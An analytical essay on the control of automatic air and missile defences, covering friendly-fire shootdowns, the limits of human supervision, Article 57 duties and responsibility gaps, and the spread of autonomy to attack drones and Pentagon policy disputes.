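On 25 February 1991 Iraq fired a missile towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and fired. Several rounds hit Missouri, but nobody died.

In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific while an American A-6 aircraft towed a target. The gun shot down the A-6 instead, and both crew members ejected. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

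On 2 March 2026, during the fighting in the Gulf, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible. If so, the accident is evidence about how fighter pilots identify other aircraft, and shows little about automatic defences on ships or on the ground.

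### The accidents compared

The last column is a judgement based on the inquiries' findings. The Tornado is the only case in which an inquiry said directly that waiting would probably have changed the outcome.

| Accident | Who decided to fire | Time available | What failed | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The captain | Under four minutes | The crew misreported the aircraft's altitude and identity | Only if someone had rechecked the data |
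| Jarrett, 1991 | The gun, in automatic mode | Probably seconds | The gun accepted chaff as a target | Perhaps, with an operator ready to override |
| Yugiri, 1996 | The gunnery officer, though the gun locked on to the wrong object | No enemy deadline, as this was an exercise | The officer gave the order too early | Yes, and the officer could have waited |
| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot crew | About one minute | Broad target profile, missing codes and a faulty IFF | Probably |
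| F/A-18, 2003 | The computer, after an officer ordered launchers to ready | Seconds after the order | A false classification or track, and confusion about the mode | Probably, if someone had examined the track |
| Flight 752, 2020 | The operator, without permission | About ten seconds, according to a Guards commander | Misaligned launcher and failed communications | Probably, if the operator had reached a superior |
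| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Enough, according to the inquiry | Faulty IFF and data link, and poor communication | Not much, without better use of the information |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Possibly a fighter pilot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Why the supervisors did not stop the shots

These accidents show that a supervisor will not reliably stop a wrong shot. On Vincennes and Gettysburg, the supervisor was the captain, who chose to shoot. A rule that the weapon may fire only with human approval would not have prevented either accident, because both captains gave that approval.

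Time helped less than the earlier arithmetic might suggest. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the captain of Vincennes had more than three. The automation bias experiments suggested that extra seconds help mainly when people have a second source of information, which the Patriot crew lacked. Gettysburg's group had other sources but did not get the information to the person who needed it.

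A supervisor adds less protection when the fault that causes the machine's error also misleads the supervisor. Suppose a supervisor normally catches 90% of the machine's wrong classifications. If half of the wrong classifications come from a fault that also misleads the supervisor, such as a dead IFF transmitter, the supervisor catches none of that half and 90% of the rest, or 45% overall. This halves the benefit of supervision in the earlier inequality for a veto, while the supervisor still wrongly lets through just as many real missiles.

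### Why the settings did not prevent them

Settings failed just as clearly, but policy documents often don't discuss the ones that failed. British and American officials write about limits on targets, area and time. Those categories cover the Patriot's target profile, but not the missing Mode 1 codes, the misaligned launcher near Tehran or the neglected IFF equipment on Gettysburg. Yet the limits in those categories depended on these details being right. An officer could approve a sensible area and target profile while the launcher's system was using the wrong heading.

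An earlier Patriot failure shows that a missing limit can also let a real missile through. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* explains that the Patriot's tracking became less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists had already written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. A firm limit on running time would have dealt with the problem until the correction arrived.

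Some preset limits could have saved aircraft from human error as well. The Tornado, the F/A-18 in Iraq and both of Gettysburg's targets were returning to a base or carrier. A returning aircraft often descends towards the defended area, so it looks more like an attacking missile than most other aircraft do. A protected corridor addresses this problem if the defences have its coordinates and cannot fire into it without a separate order. But an enemy who discovers the corridor can send missiles along it, so commanders would have to move it often.

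A rule against firing at a climbing aircraft on a civilian route might have saved Iran Air 655, because the ship's own data showed that the aircraft met both conditions. The rule would have had to use the sensor data directly. If it had relied on the crew's reports, it would not have prevented the firing, because they mistakenly reported that the aircraft was diving.

### Why there is no error rate

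Accident counts are poor evidence that people err more than machines, because accidents enter the record only when every safeguard has failed. When a supervisor correctly refuses to fire, or a preset speed limit rules out an airliner as a target, there is usually no wreckage and no inquiry.

Scattered reports suggest that near misses are much more common than shootdowns. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false alarms about missile attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, besides cases where Patriots detected or fired at false targets. In 2003 Patriot operators again sometimes saw ballistic missiles that did not exist, according to a CBS report quoted in the AI Incident Database. In one episode, which The Register (2004) also quotes, a technician from the manufacturer burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The technician may have prevented a mistaken launch,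 but nobody has published a count of such cases.

Patriot's error rate in the 2003 war depends on what the errors are divided by. Hawley says two of 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, or 18%, but with so few engagements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The coalition flew 41,000 flights, so the same two errors amount to one in 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the rate at about one in a million observations or lower.

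None of these figures compares supervised with automatic operation. The launcher that shot down the F/A-18 fired automatically. The British summary describes the crew that shot down the Tornado as launching the missile themselves, although Hawley blames both losses on the army's reliance on automatic mode. If the British description is right, each mode produced one error. The number of correct decisions in each mode is not public.

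Secrecy makes the comparison harder. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the navy removed many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions before releasing it. After the F/A-18 inquiry, CENTCOM published a summary stating that soldiers had violated launch procedures, without giving further detail, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* noted that in April 2003 CENTCOM had not disclosed how many Patriot missiles its forces had fired.

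### Data that could settle the comparison

CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken engagements by autonomous and other weapons. For air defence, each navy or army would need to log every track its system assessed, the mode and settings at the time, what the object turned out to be, and whether the system fired. It would also need to log missiles that got through and, for supervised modes, every veto and whether it was right.

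A simple comparison of the logs could still be misleading, because crews switch to automatic mode when they expect an attack and so use the two modes in different traffic. Analysts would have to compare engagements with similar threats, traffic and equipment, or replay the same recorded tracks to crews in one mode and to the computer alone in the other.

They would also need a great many tracks. If one mode wrongly fires at a share *p*₁ of harmless tracks and the other at a share *p*₂, and both are small, the number of tracks needed in each mode is roughly

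*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates are 1 and 2 in 10,000, *n* is about 235,000. If each flight counted once, the Iraq war's 41,000 flights would supply less than a fifth of the tracks needed for one mode. Counting each battery's observations separately would give far more tracks, but they would not be independent, because an aircraft with a broken transmitter looks suspicious to every battery it passes.

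Simulators could supply enough cases and let researchers assign the operating mode at random. They are less useful for measuring vigilance, because a crew in a simulator expects something to happen. When Major General Michael Vane asked for help after the 2003 shootdowns, he described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A fair test of supervision would have to include that boredom, using real watches in which most crews see no attack.

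## Whether responsibility can rest on a decision made earlier

Better records could show whether supervised or automatic defences make fewer mistakes, but not who should be held responsible for the remaining mistakes. When a gun in automatic mode shoots down an airliner, the last human decision may have come an hour or a month earlier. Lawyers disagree about whether that decision can satisfy the duties that govern an attack, and philosophers disagree about whether the person who made it can fairly be blamed.

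### What counts as one attack

Many duties in Additional Protocol I apply to "attacks", which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. A ship that shoots down a missile is therefore carrying out an attack. The definition does not settle where one attack ends and the next begins. Lawyers argued about this before autonomous weapons existed, but the question matters more for a gun that can fire at several objects on a single order.

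If each engagement is an attack, somebody must judge whether each one is lawful. If the whole period of activation is a single attack, the captain's judgement when switching the gun to automatic may cover everything that follows. Lawyers also have to decide when an attack begins, because the gun may be active for weeks before an approaching object sets it off. The answers to these two questions lead to three main readings.

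| Reading | When a person must judge | What the person judges | How long the duty to call off the attack lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each engagement, starting when an object triggers the gun | In the seconds before firing | This object and its surroundings | Seconds |
| Each engagement, starting at activation | Before activation | Every shot the gun might fire, separately | From activation until each shot |
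| The whole operation | Before activation | The total expected harm and advantage | Until somebody switches the gun off |

The ICRC takes the second reading because no person acts after activation. That argument depends on the weapon being lawful to use. Someone who shares Sharkey's view could reply that people must make the assessment when the target appears, so a weapon that leaves no time for it is unlawful.

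The ICRC also points to the 1996 rules on landmines, under which several of the usual rules on attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. This shows that states can write such a rule, but it is weaker evidence that the general law already contains one, since states wrote the 1996 rules specifically for mines and similar devices.

The ICRC raises the whole-operation reading as a question and does not attribute it to any government. The closest state practice concerns proportionality, where Britain and nine other states, including France and Germany, assess military advantage from the attack as a whole and not only from isolated parts of it. The US military's law of war manual takes a similar position.

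The ICRC accepts this approach for related strikes, such as loitering munitions hitting several radars to disable one air-defence system. But it insists that an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, and it would assess unrelated strikes separately. By that test, shots at eight missiles in one raid might count as a single attack, but shots at missiles from unconnected raids would not, even if the gun stayed on for the month between them.

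### Article 57, step by step

Article 57 of the protocol sets out the precautions attackers must take. It begins by requiring constant care to spare civilians in "military operations", a wider term than "attacks". The crew must therefore take that care while the gun is switched on but not firing, whichever reading of "attack" is correct.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Before activating a gun, a captain can study the air traffic, the target profile and the state of the identification equipment, but Sari argues that the captain cannot complete the verification before the object arrives.

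Planners must also choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. For a ship, this covers whether to use manual or automatic mode, and whether to intercept a missile over empty water or over a shipping lane. The rule of proportionality also applies at this stage.

Article 57 then requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. A ship's crew can broadcast a warning before activating the gun, but not in the last eight seconds. Finally, when several targets would give a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least, though a crew facing one missile has only one target.

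This account is harder to apply to ships, because Article 49 applies these rules mainly to warfare that may affect civilians on land, and a separate paragraph of Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. However, the ICRC regards the detailed duties as customary law too, which may apply to a ship where the treaty text does not. In the UNIDIR exercise manual *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) apply the same principles to naval cases and add that the law of naval warfare makes them more specific.

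### When nobody can call off the shot

Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The sentence does not specify who must act and contains no exception for fast weapons. The customary rule, as the ICRC states it, is to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend such an attack.

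In an engagement that lasts eight seconds, this duty may require nothing of the operator. If the operator cannot tell that a track is an airliner, its civilian status has not become apparent. If the operator realises it one second before the gun fires and cannot reach the override in time, stopping the shot was not feasible. A navy could therefore argue that using a sufficiently fast weapon never breaches the duty.

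This argument fails if the law requires attackers to choose a slower weapon that leaves time to intervene, as the ICRC says it may. The ICRC adds that attackers may have to prefer an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not, and that technical features such as automatic shutdown do not fulfil the duty by themselves. Against a low-flying supersonic missile, there may be no slower defence that works, and the captain could then lawfully rely on a fast one after taking the other precautions.

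The duty requires much more of the crew between engagements. Suppose that on the twelfth day the crew learns that airliners now fly over the ship. Under the whole-operation reading, the attack is still in progress, so the crew must suspend it if the new traffic makes the attack unlawful. The ICRC's reading gives the same result, because it treats every possible attack as having begun at activation. Only the first reading limits the duty to the last few seconds.

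Treating the whole operation as one attack lets the captain's original judgement cover the most shots, but it also makes the duty to suspend the attack last as long as the gun is on. A government that relied on this reading could therefore not consistently claim that nobody had to reconsider after the gun was switched on.

### An hour in open sea and a month near an air corridor

The invented figures from the earlier example show how the readings differ. The gun mistakes one in 10,000 harmless aircraft for a missile. Two harmless aircraft pass each hour in open sea, and 20 pass each hour near an air corridor. Suppose also that the captain activates the gun for an hour because there is a 10% chance that a missile will arrive, that a ship on station for thirty days can expect three missiles, and that the gun fires once at each missile.

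| Use | Expected shots at harmless aircraft | Expected shots at missiles | Share of shots that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, open sea | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| One hour, air corridor | 0.002 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Thirty days, open sea | 0.144 | 3 | 5% |
| Thirty days, air corridor | 1.44 | 3 | 32% |

For the hour in open sea, the second and third readings give the same answer. The captain can be confident that any shot will almost certainly be at a missile, and the total risk to aircraft is tiny. Under the first reading, even this use is doubtful, because somebody would still have to judge the track in the seconds before the gun fires.

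The share of wrong shots is higher in the thirty-day cases because the captain leaves the gun on through hundreds of hours when aircraft keep passing and an attack is unlikely. Time alone does not raise the share. If missiles kept arriving over open sea at the rate expected in that first hour, it would stay at 0.2% all month, although the number of wrong shots would grow.

Near the air corridor, almost one shot in three would be at a harmless aircraft, and the chance of at least one such shot in the month is about 76%. Under the ICRC's reading, the captain must ensure that any shot would be lawful, which no captain could do given these probabilities.

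The whole-operation reading, which treats the gun's month of operation as one attack on missiles, risks turning mistakes about identity into harm that a commander may trade for military advantage. That is a good reason to reject it. Under this reading, somebody could describe an airliner that the gun hits as incidental harm, which the law tolerates unless it is excessive. The captain would then weigh 1.44 aircraft against protection from three missiles, and that comparison might appear to justify the month of operation. If each engagement is an attack, however, the airliner was itself the object of an attack, and no military advantage makes a civilian aircraft a lawful target.

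Even if a court accepted that reading, leaving the gun in automatic mode for the month would probably still be unlawful. Article 57 requires feasible precautions whether or not the harm would be excessive. The captain could keep the gun in manual mode when no attack is likely, or move the ship away from the corridor.

### Debris and other harm from a correct shot

A gun can kill civilians even when it correctly identifies a missile. In one of the exercises by Persi Paoli and colleagues, a warship protects a merchant vessel from missiles and drones that an armed group launches from shore. The warship's crew cannot see the vessel, so they must rely on radar and on the position signals that ships transmit. The listed risks include debris falling near civilian vessels and the weapon locking on to the merchant vessel's radar return instead of the missile's.

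These two risks raise different legal problems. A shot at the merchant vessel is a failure of distinction. Harm from missile debris is incidental on any reading, because the missile was a lawful target. The captain must therefore minimise that harm and judge whether it would be excessive. Holding fire could also kill civilians, since the missile is heading for the merchant vessel.

During an hour in open sea, the captain can check what lies below the likely interception points, but nobody can know which ferry will be there in the third week of a month-long period. If the operation is judged as a whole, the captain could offset a dangerous interception over a ferry with several safe ones over empty water. If each engagement is judged separately, the captain must rule out the dangerous shot beforehand, for example by setting a sector in which the gun needs human approval.

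In another exercise, high-speed drones approach an airbase, and intercepting them may scatter debris over a populated area. The formation may include decoys and reconnaissance drones as well as armed ones. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the whole formation is one military objective or only parts of it are, and where the defenders should engage it, but they deliberately give no legal answers. Engaging the drones earlier, over emptier ground, would reduce the danger from debris but leave less time to work out which drones are armed.

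### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The moral dispute is about whether anyone deserves blame for a wrongful death. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. He then considered who could be responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it.

The programmers might be held responsible, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, and a machine that learns may act in ways they could not predict. The commander ordered its use, but blaming the commander seems unfair if orders do not determine what the machine attacks. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong because no one could properly bear the responsibility.

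Sparrow's argument concerns machines that learn from experience and choose for themselves. A Phalanx with fixed tests leaves a much smaller gap in responsibility. If it fires at an airliner that met its tests for a target, it has worked as designed, and the captain could have learned beforehand that this might happen. The argument applies more strongly if engineers add learned recognition that can declare new targets, or let an AI agent interpret the captain's orders.

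Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, warns that when roles aren't clearly assigned, people tend to blame the operator nearest the system. Longo calls this operator the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. On a ship, this operator could be a sailor who happened to be at the override in the gun's 500th hour and had chosen neither its mode nor its settings.

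### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a way to close the gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). As Liu and Xu explain, they started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that they own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for human control of a machine:

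- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** Its actions trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A decision made earlier can satisfy both conditions without anyone acting at the moment of firing. An operator who approves each shot without understanding the system can still fail the second condition.

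The tracking condition concerns how closely the gun's behaviour follows the captain's reasons. The captain wants the gun to hit missiles and spare aircraft, but the gun responds only to measurements such as speed and heading. During an hour in an empty sea, hardly anything except a missile produces the readings that make the gun fire, so its behaviour closely follows the captain's reasons. Near the air corridor, some airliners produce the same readings, and the gun treats them as missiles. Tracking therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the machine, and a ship that meets the condition in one place can fail it in another with the same settings.

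It is unclear how much tracking is enough. Even near the corridor, the gun spares 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless aircraft, but the theory sets no acceptable error rate. A gun that takes no account of ships below the interception point fails at tracking more clearly, because it cannot respond to the danger that debris poses to a ferry. The crew must therefore clear the area or restrict where the gun can fire.

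If the gun is active for an hour, the captain can satisfy the tracing condition by understanding the target profile and checking the traffic before activation. Over a month, watches change and a new captain may take command, perhaps knowing little more than that the gun is on. The new captain can satisfy the condition again by examining the settings and personally renewing the order.

Such renewals can become a formality. Longo notes that organisations translate principles such as meaningful human control into logs and authorisations, which may show control only on paper. A signature satisfies tracing only if the person signing could explain which targets the gun would engage that day. The officer whose order led a Patriot to shoot down an F/A-18 in 2003 was easy to identify, but had not intended the order to launch anything.

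### Command responsibility and what a captain could foresee

Officers can reply to Sparrow that commanders have always been responsible for force that others deliver. An officer who orders an artillery barrage does not choose where each shell lands, but is still responsible for the decision to fire. The ICRC likewise holds that a human always makes the decision to carry out an attack and remains accountable for judging whether it is lawful. However, it leaves open how courts or armed forces should hold users of autonomous weapons to account.

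The legal doctrine of command responsibility fits this reply less well than its name suggests. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A gun cannot commit a crime, so any liability has to come from the captain's own decision to activate the gun or leave it on.

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians. A captain who took care, activated the gun for an hour and hit a stray airliner would probably have committed no crime, but one who knew of the 76% risk near the corridor and left the gun on for a month would be much closer to recklessness. States are responsible for violations by their armed forces even when no individual is guilty, so they may owe victims' families compensation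 when there is nobody to punish. State responsibility does not answer Sparrow, who was looking for a person who deserves the blame.

The main objection to relying on the captain's decision is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what they could not foresee. This is persuasive for a hidden radar fault, but it does not excuse the month spent near the corridor. The captain could have known that an airliner would probably match the profile, even without knowing which one.

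Taken too far, the objection would let captains escape responsibility by never asking about error rates. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could trigger it, so in its view the captain's ignorance would be part of the violation rather than an excuse.

Nobody would be to blame for some deaths even then, such as those caused by faults that careful testing had missed. Ordinary shells and missiles also malfunction, and few people conclude that it is always wrong to use them. Unpredictable learned behaviour is harder to excuse this way, because somebody chose the weapon knowing they could not predict what it would do.

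### A rule or ruling that would settle it

A treaty could settle the legal dispute by stating that each engagement is an attack, that the attack begins at activation, and that the duty to suspend it lasts until the weapon fires or someone switches it off. The treaty could also require the commander to reconsider at fixed intervals, and whenever the traffic, the threat or the settings change. If the commander could not lawfully activate the weapon at that point, it would have to come out of automatic mode.

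States may find it easier to agree on these duties than on the meaning of "attack". Persi Paoli and colleagues report that earlier UNIDIR research traced many disagreements about autonomous weapons to older disputes over humanitarian law. It found that states might not be ready to adopt a single interpretation but were very interested in practical measures for complying with the law. A rule requiring renewal and suspension would protect airliners near the corridor even if governments never agreed on whether a month of automatic defence counts as one attack or many.

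In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument on the basis of the experts' draft report. The non-binding elements that the experts adopted in September do not specify how long one decision can last. Until a treaty specifies this, a government could set the rule for its own forces in its military manual.

A court could also decide the question after an accident, but it would need jurisdiction over the law of armed conflict and access to the weapon's settings and records. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the court ruled on the merits. That case concerned a captain who chose to fire. In a case about an automatic defence that hit an airliner, the judges would have to decide whether the airliner was the target of a separate attack or incidental harm in a longer attack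 on missiles, and whether the crew's duty to suspend that attack applied the whole time the gun was on.

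## Whether the exception stays limited to defence

Critics of automatic missile defence fear that governments will use it as a precedent for automatic attack. If a ship may fire at missiles without anyone approving the shot, an official could argue that a drone may fire at tanks on the same terms. Supporters reply that missile defence is unusual and that officials can write a rule that covers only that.

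Five features set missile defence apart: nobody is aboard the target, the area is small and known, the ship's gun is active only briefly, an attack is under way, and the crew may have too little time to approve the shot. Only the lack of time is a reason to remove the person from the decision. The other four features limit the harm the weapon can do without human approval. A weapon without these four features may therefore need to act as quickly as a ship's gun but be far more dangerous to operate without that approval.

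| Use | Nobody aboard the target | Small, known area | Short activation | Attack under way | Too little time to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Yes | Yes, though it moves with the ship | Possible | Yes | Often |
| Counter-drone gun at a base | Yes | Yes | Difficult, as drones may come at any hour | Usually | Only against many drones |
| Defence of an uncrewed vessel | Only against missiles and drones | Moves with the vessel | Difficult on long patrols | Yes | Sometimes |
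| Strike on a missile launcher | No | No, the weapon has to search | Possible | Between launches | Sometimes |
| Drone that hunts vehicles | No | Possible | Yes, the battery limits it | Not necessarily | Rarely |
| Drone that hunts people | No | Possible | Yes, the battery limits it | Not necessarily | Rarely |

### Counter-drone guns and uncrewed vessels

A gun that protects a base from drones is the weapon most similar to the ship's gun. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected one called Bullfrog, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026). It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. The article cites it as an example of autonomous weapons already in the field, but a person can still decide when to fire a weapon that aims automatically.

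A guard usually has time to respond to a single drone. A small drone flying at 30 metres per second needs more than a minute to cover two kilometres. If 20 arrive together, the guard has about three seconds for each, so the case for automatic fire depends on how many drones arrive at once. A base may also have to keep its gun active for weeks. Near a town, the guard has to worry about falling bullets and about civilian drones, which are much less common in open sea.

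The case for automatic defence is weaker for an uncrewed vessel because a missile that gets through kills nobody on board. This lowers the harm from a missed threat in the earlier inequality for a supervisor's veto, so a navy can let the supervisor hold fire more often. Yet American policy, in Directive 3000.09, sets looser conditions for exempting the defence of uncrewed vessels than for crewed ships. Both exemptions allow only equipment to be targeted, but a boat with people in it is also equipment, so this restriction does not clearly protect them.

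### Strikes on launchers

A commander under attack has good reason to want an enemy launcher destroyed quickly, because destroying it can stop more missiles than any gun can, and the launcher may drive away within minutes of firing. It is also a military objective by nature, which would satisfy the ICRC's rule on targets.

The other safeguards are mostly absent when the target is a missile launcher. A launcher has a crew and may be parked in a town, and the weapon has to search for it among other lorries. A ship's gun can use an object's high speed towards the ship as evidence of an attack, but a parked vehicle gives no such sign. An official who described the exception as "defence against missiles" could still claim that it covered launchers. This use is the most likely in the table to stretch the exception, because it is an attack with a defensive purpose.

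### Drones that choose targets in Ukraine

Armed forces have been moving towards drones that pick their own targets because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, or find and kill the pilot. A drone that needs neither the link nor the pilot is useful even when a person would have plenty of time to decide. Offensive autonomy would therefore probably have spread in Ukraine even if no navy had ever used automatic guns to defend its ships.

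The best-documented case is an attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other civilians. Investigators found that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, according to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report (Kramer, 2026). Once near the station, the drone was to choose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. It hit a wall first and exploded.

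Investigators based this on wreckage from the fatal strike and others. The drones had no antennas and carried small Nvidia computers, whose unencrypted memory held terrain images and code showing what the drones should look for. Meduza (2026) notes that Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and that the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the published article. The evidence that Russia is testing such drones is therefore stronger than the public evidence about the one used in the fatal strike.

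War on the Rocks (2026) describes the attack as reportedly the first documented case of civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. But in Kramer's account, people chose the petrol station and the type of object to hit. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, claimed more narrowly that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. Landmines, which the ICRC treats as rudimentary autonomous weapons, had killed civilians in Ukraine long before this attack.

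The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building. The three people therefore died because of poor navigation, not because software mistook them for a target, so better target recognition would not have saved them.

On paper, the attack also had three of the features that make missile defence acceptable. The intended target was an object, the operators knew the location, and the drone was active for only one flight. These limits gave no protection because the operators had aimed the drone at a petrol station, a civilian place from which no attack was coming. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been using fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices as test targets.

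Reports of drones hunting soldiers are less certain. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes a claim from June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop. The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said the drones had lost their communications link and relied on onboard AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Kokhanovskyy builds such drones, so his claim is weaker evidence than recovered wreckage.

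The Saker Scout, another Ukrainian drone, looks for 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. The same article reports that on 7 May two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO country, when they were meant to hit one in Russia. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. One theory in the Latvian military was that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, perhaps after jamming had disrupted them. If so, the drones found a target that matched their profile, but the limit on area failed to keep them out of Latvia.

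### What British officials have said

The Financial Times article is also the main source for the claim that Britain is reconsidering human control. In late May 2026 Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the newspaper in Riga that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain needed "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said this was because adversaries would not care about having a human in the loop, and insisted that it fitted existing policy.

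Carns has a good case on the text of the policy. The 2022 statement contains no rule that humans should always choose the targets, in either defence or attack, although the newspaper describes ministers as re-examining such a rule. Carns's own example was of attack, since he pointed to British missiles that already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law, told the newspaper that no specific British commitment explicitly bans taking people out of targeting decisions, but that doing so could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility and civilian protection.

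Carns's remark would contradict the policy if "out of the loop" also meant that nobody had set adequate limits on the weapon. The weapon would then be "fully autonomous", and the government again rejected such weapons in a 2024 submission to the UN.

The evidence for a formal review is weaker than the headline suggests. In February the government began reviewing the regulation of uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence, which it said must be "fit for the current era of threat". That could lead to looser rules on targeting, or to faster permission to fly test drones. Separately, the newspaper says some officials want human involvement to be optional. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) repeats the story and cites the Financial Times, so it is not independent confirmation.

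Britain has since changed prime minister and has continued to invest. War on the Rocks reports that Britain's defence plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and that a deal signed in August lets the country train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. These commitments show Britain's interest in the technology, but not how much control people will keep over the resulting weapons.

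### The American targeting doctrine

American doctrine provides better evidence that an argument used for missile defence is now being applied to attack. In April 2026 the US military revised its publication on how it chooses targets. It did not release the text, but Bloomberg reviewed it and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

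Speed is the traditional reason for automatic defence, but here it appears in a document about American targeting in general. However, the passage describes what may happen in the future. The document also recognises serious moral and legal dilemmas, calls for clear ethical guidelines without supplying them, and tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight. An appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking.

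The Pentagon replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The reply describes present practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine. Its statement about targeting also covers only AI. A Phalanx in automatic mode selects and strikes targets, but the Pentagon may not count it as AI because it uses fixed rules. The department did not explain which decisions are "critical".

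In September Hegseth proposed a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), its approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed capabilities and deliver "persistent combat power". That wording does not confine the command to defence. But a person can still choose an uncrewed weapon's targets, so creating the command does not by itself remove anyone from a decision to fire.

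### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American officials had already used a missile-defence example in an argument about autonomous weapons in general. Anthropic supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon on condition that nobody used them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

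Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, said the government, not individual companies, should have the final say over how it uses the technology.

Michael has confirmed using a missile-defence hypothetical. In a March 2026 podcast, he described asking about a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. He said a human operator might not be able to tell what to aim at, but an automatic response would carry little risk because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". Michael was relying on special features of the defensive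 case, in which the target is an object, the area is empty and an attack is under way.

Accounts of Amodei's answer conflict. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, dates the exchange to early December and cites people familiar with the administration as saying that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) cites a defence official who described a similar answer, but about an intercontinental ballistic missile and at a January meeting. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

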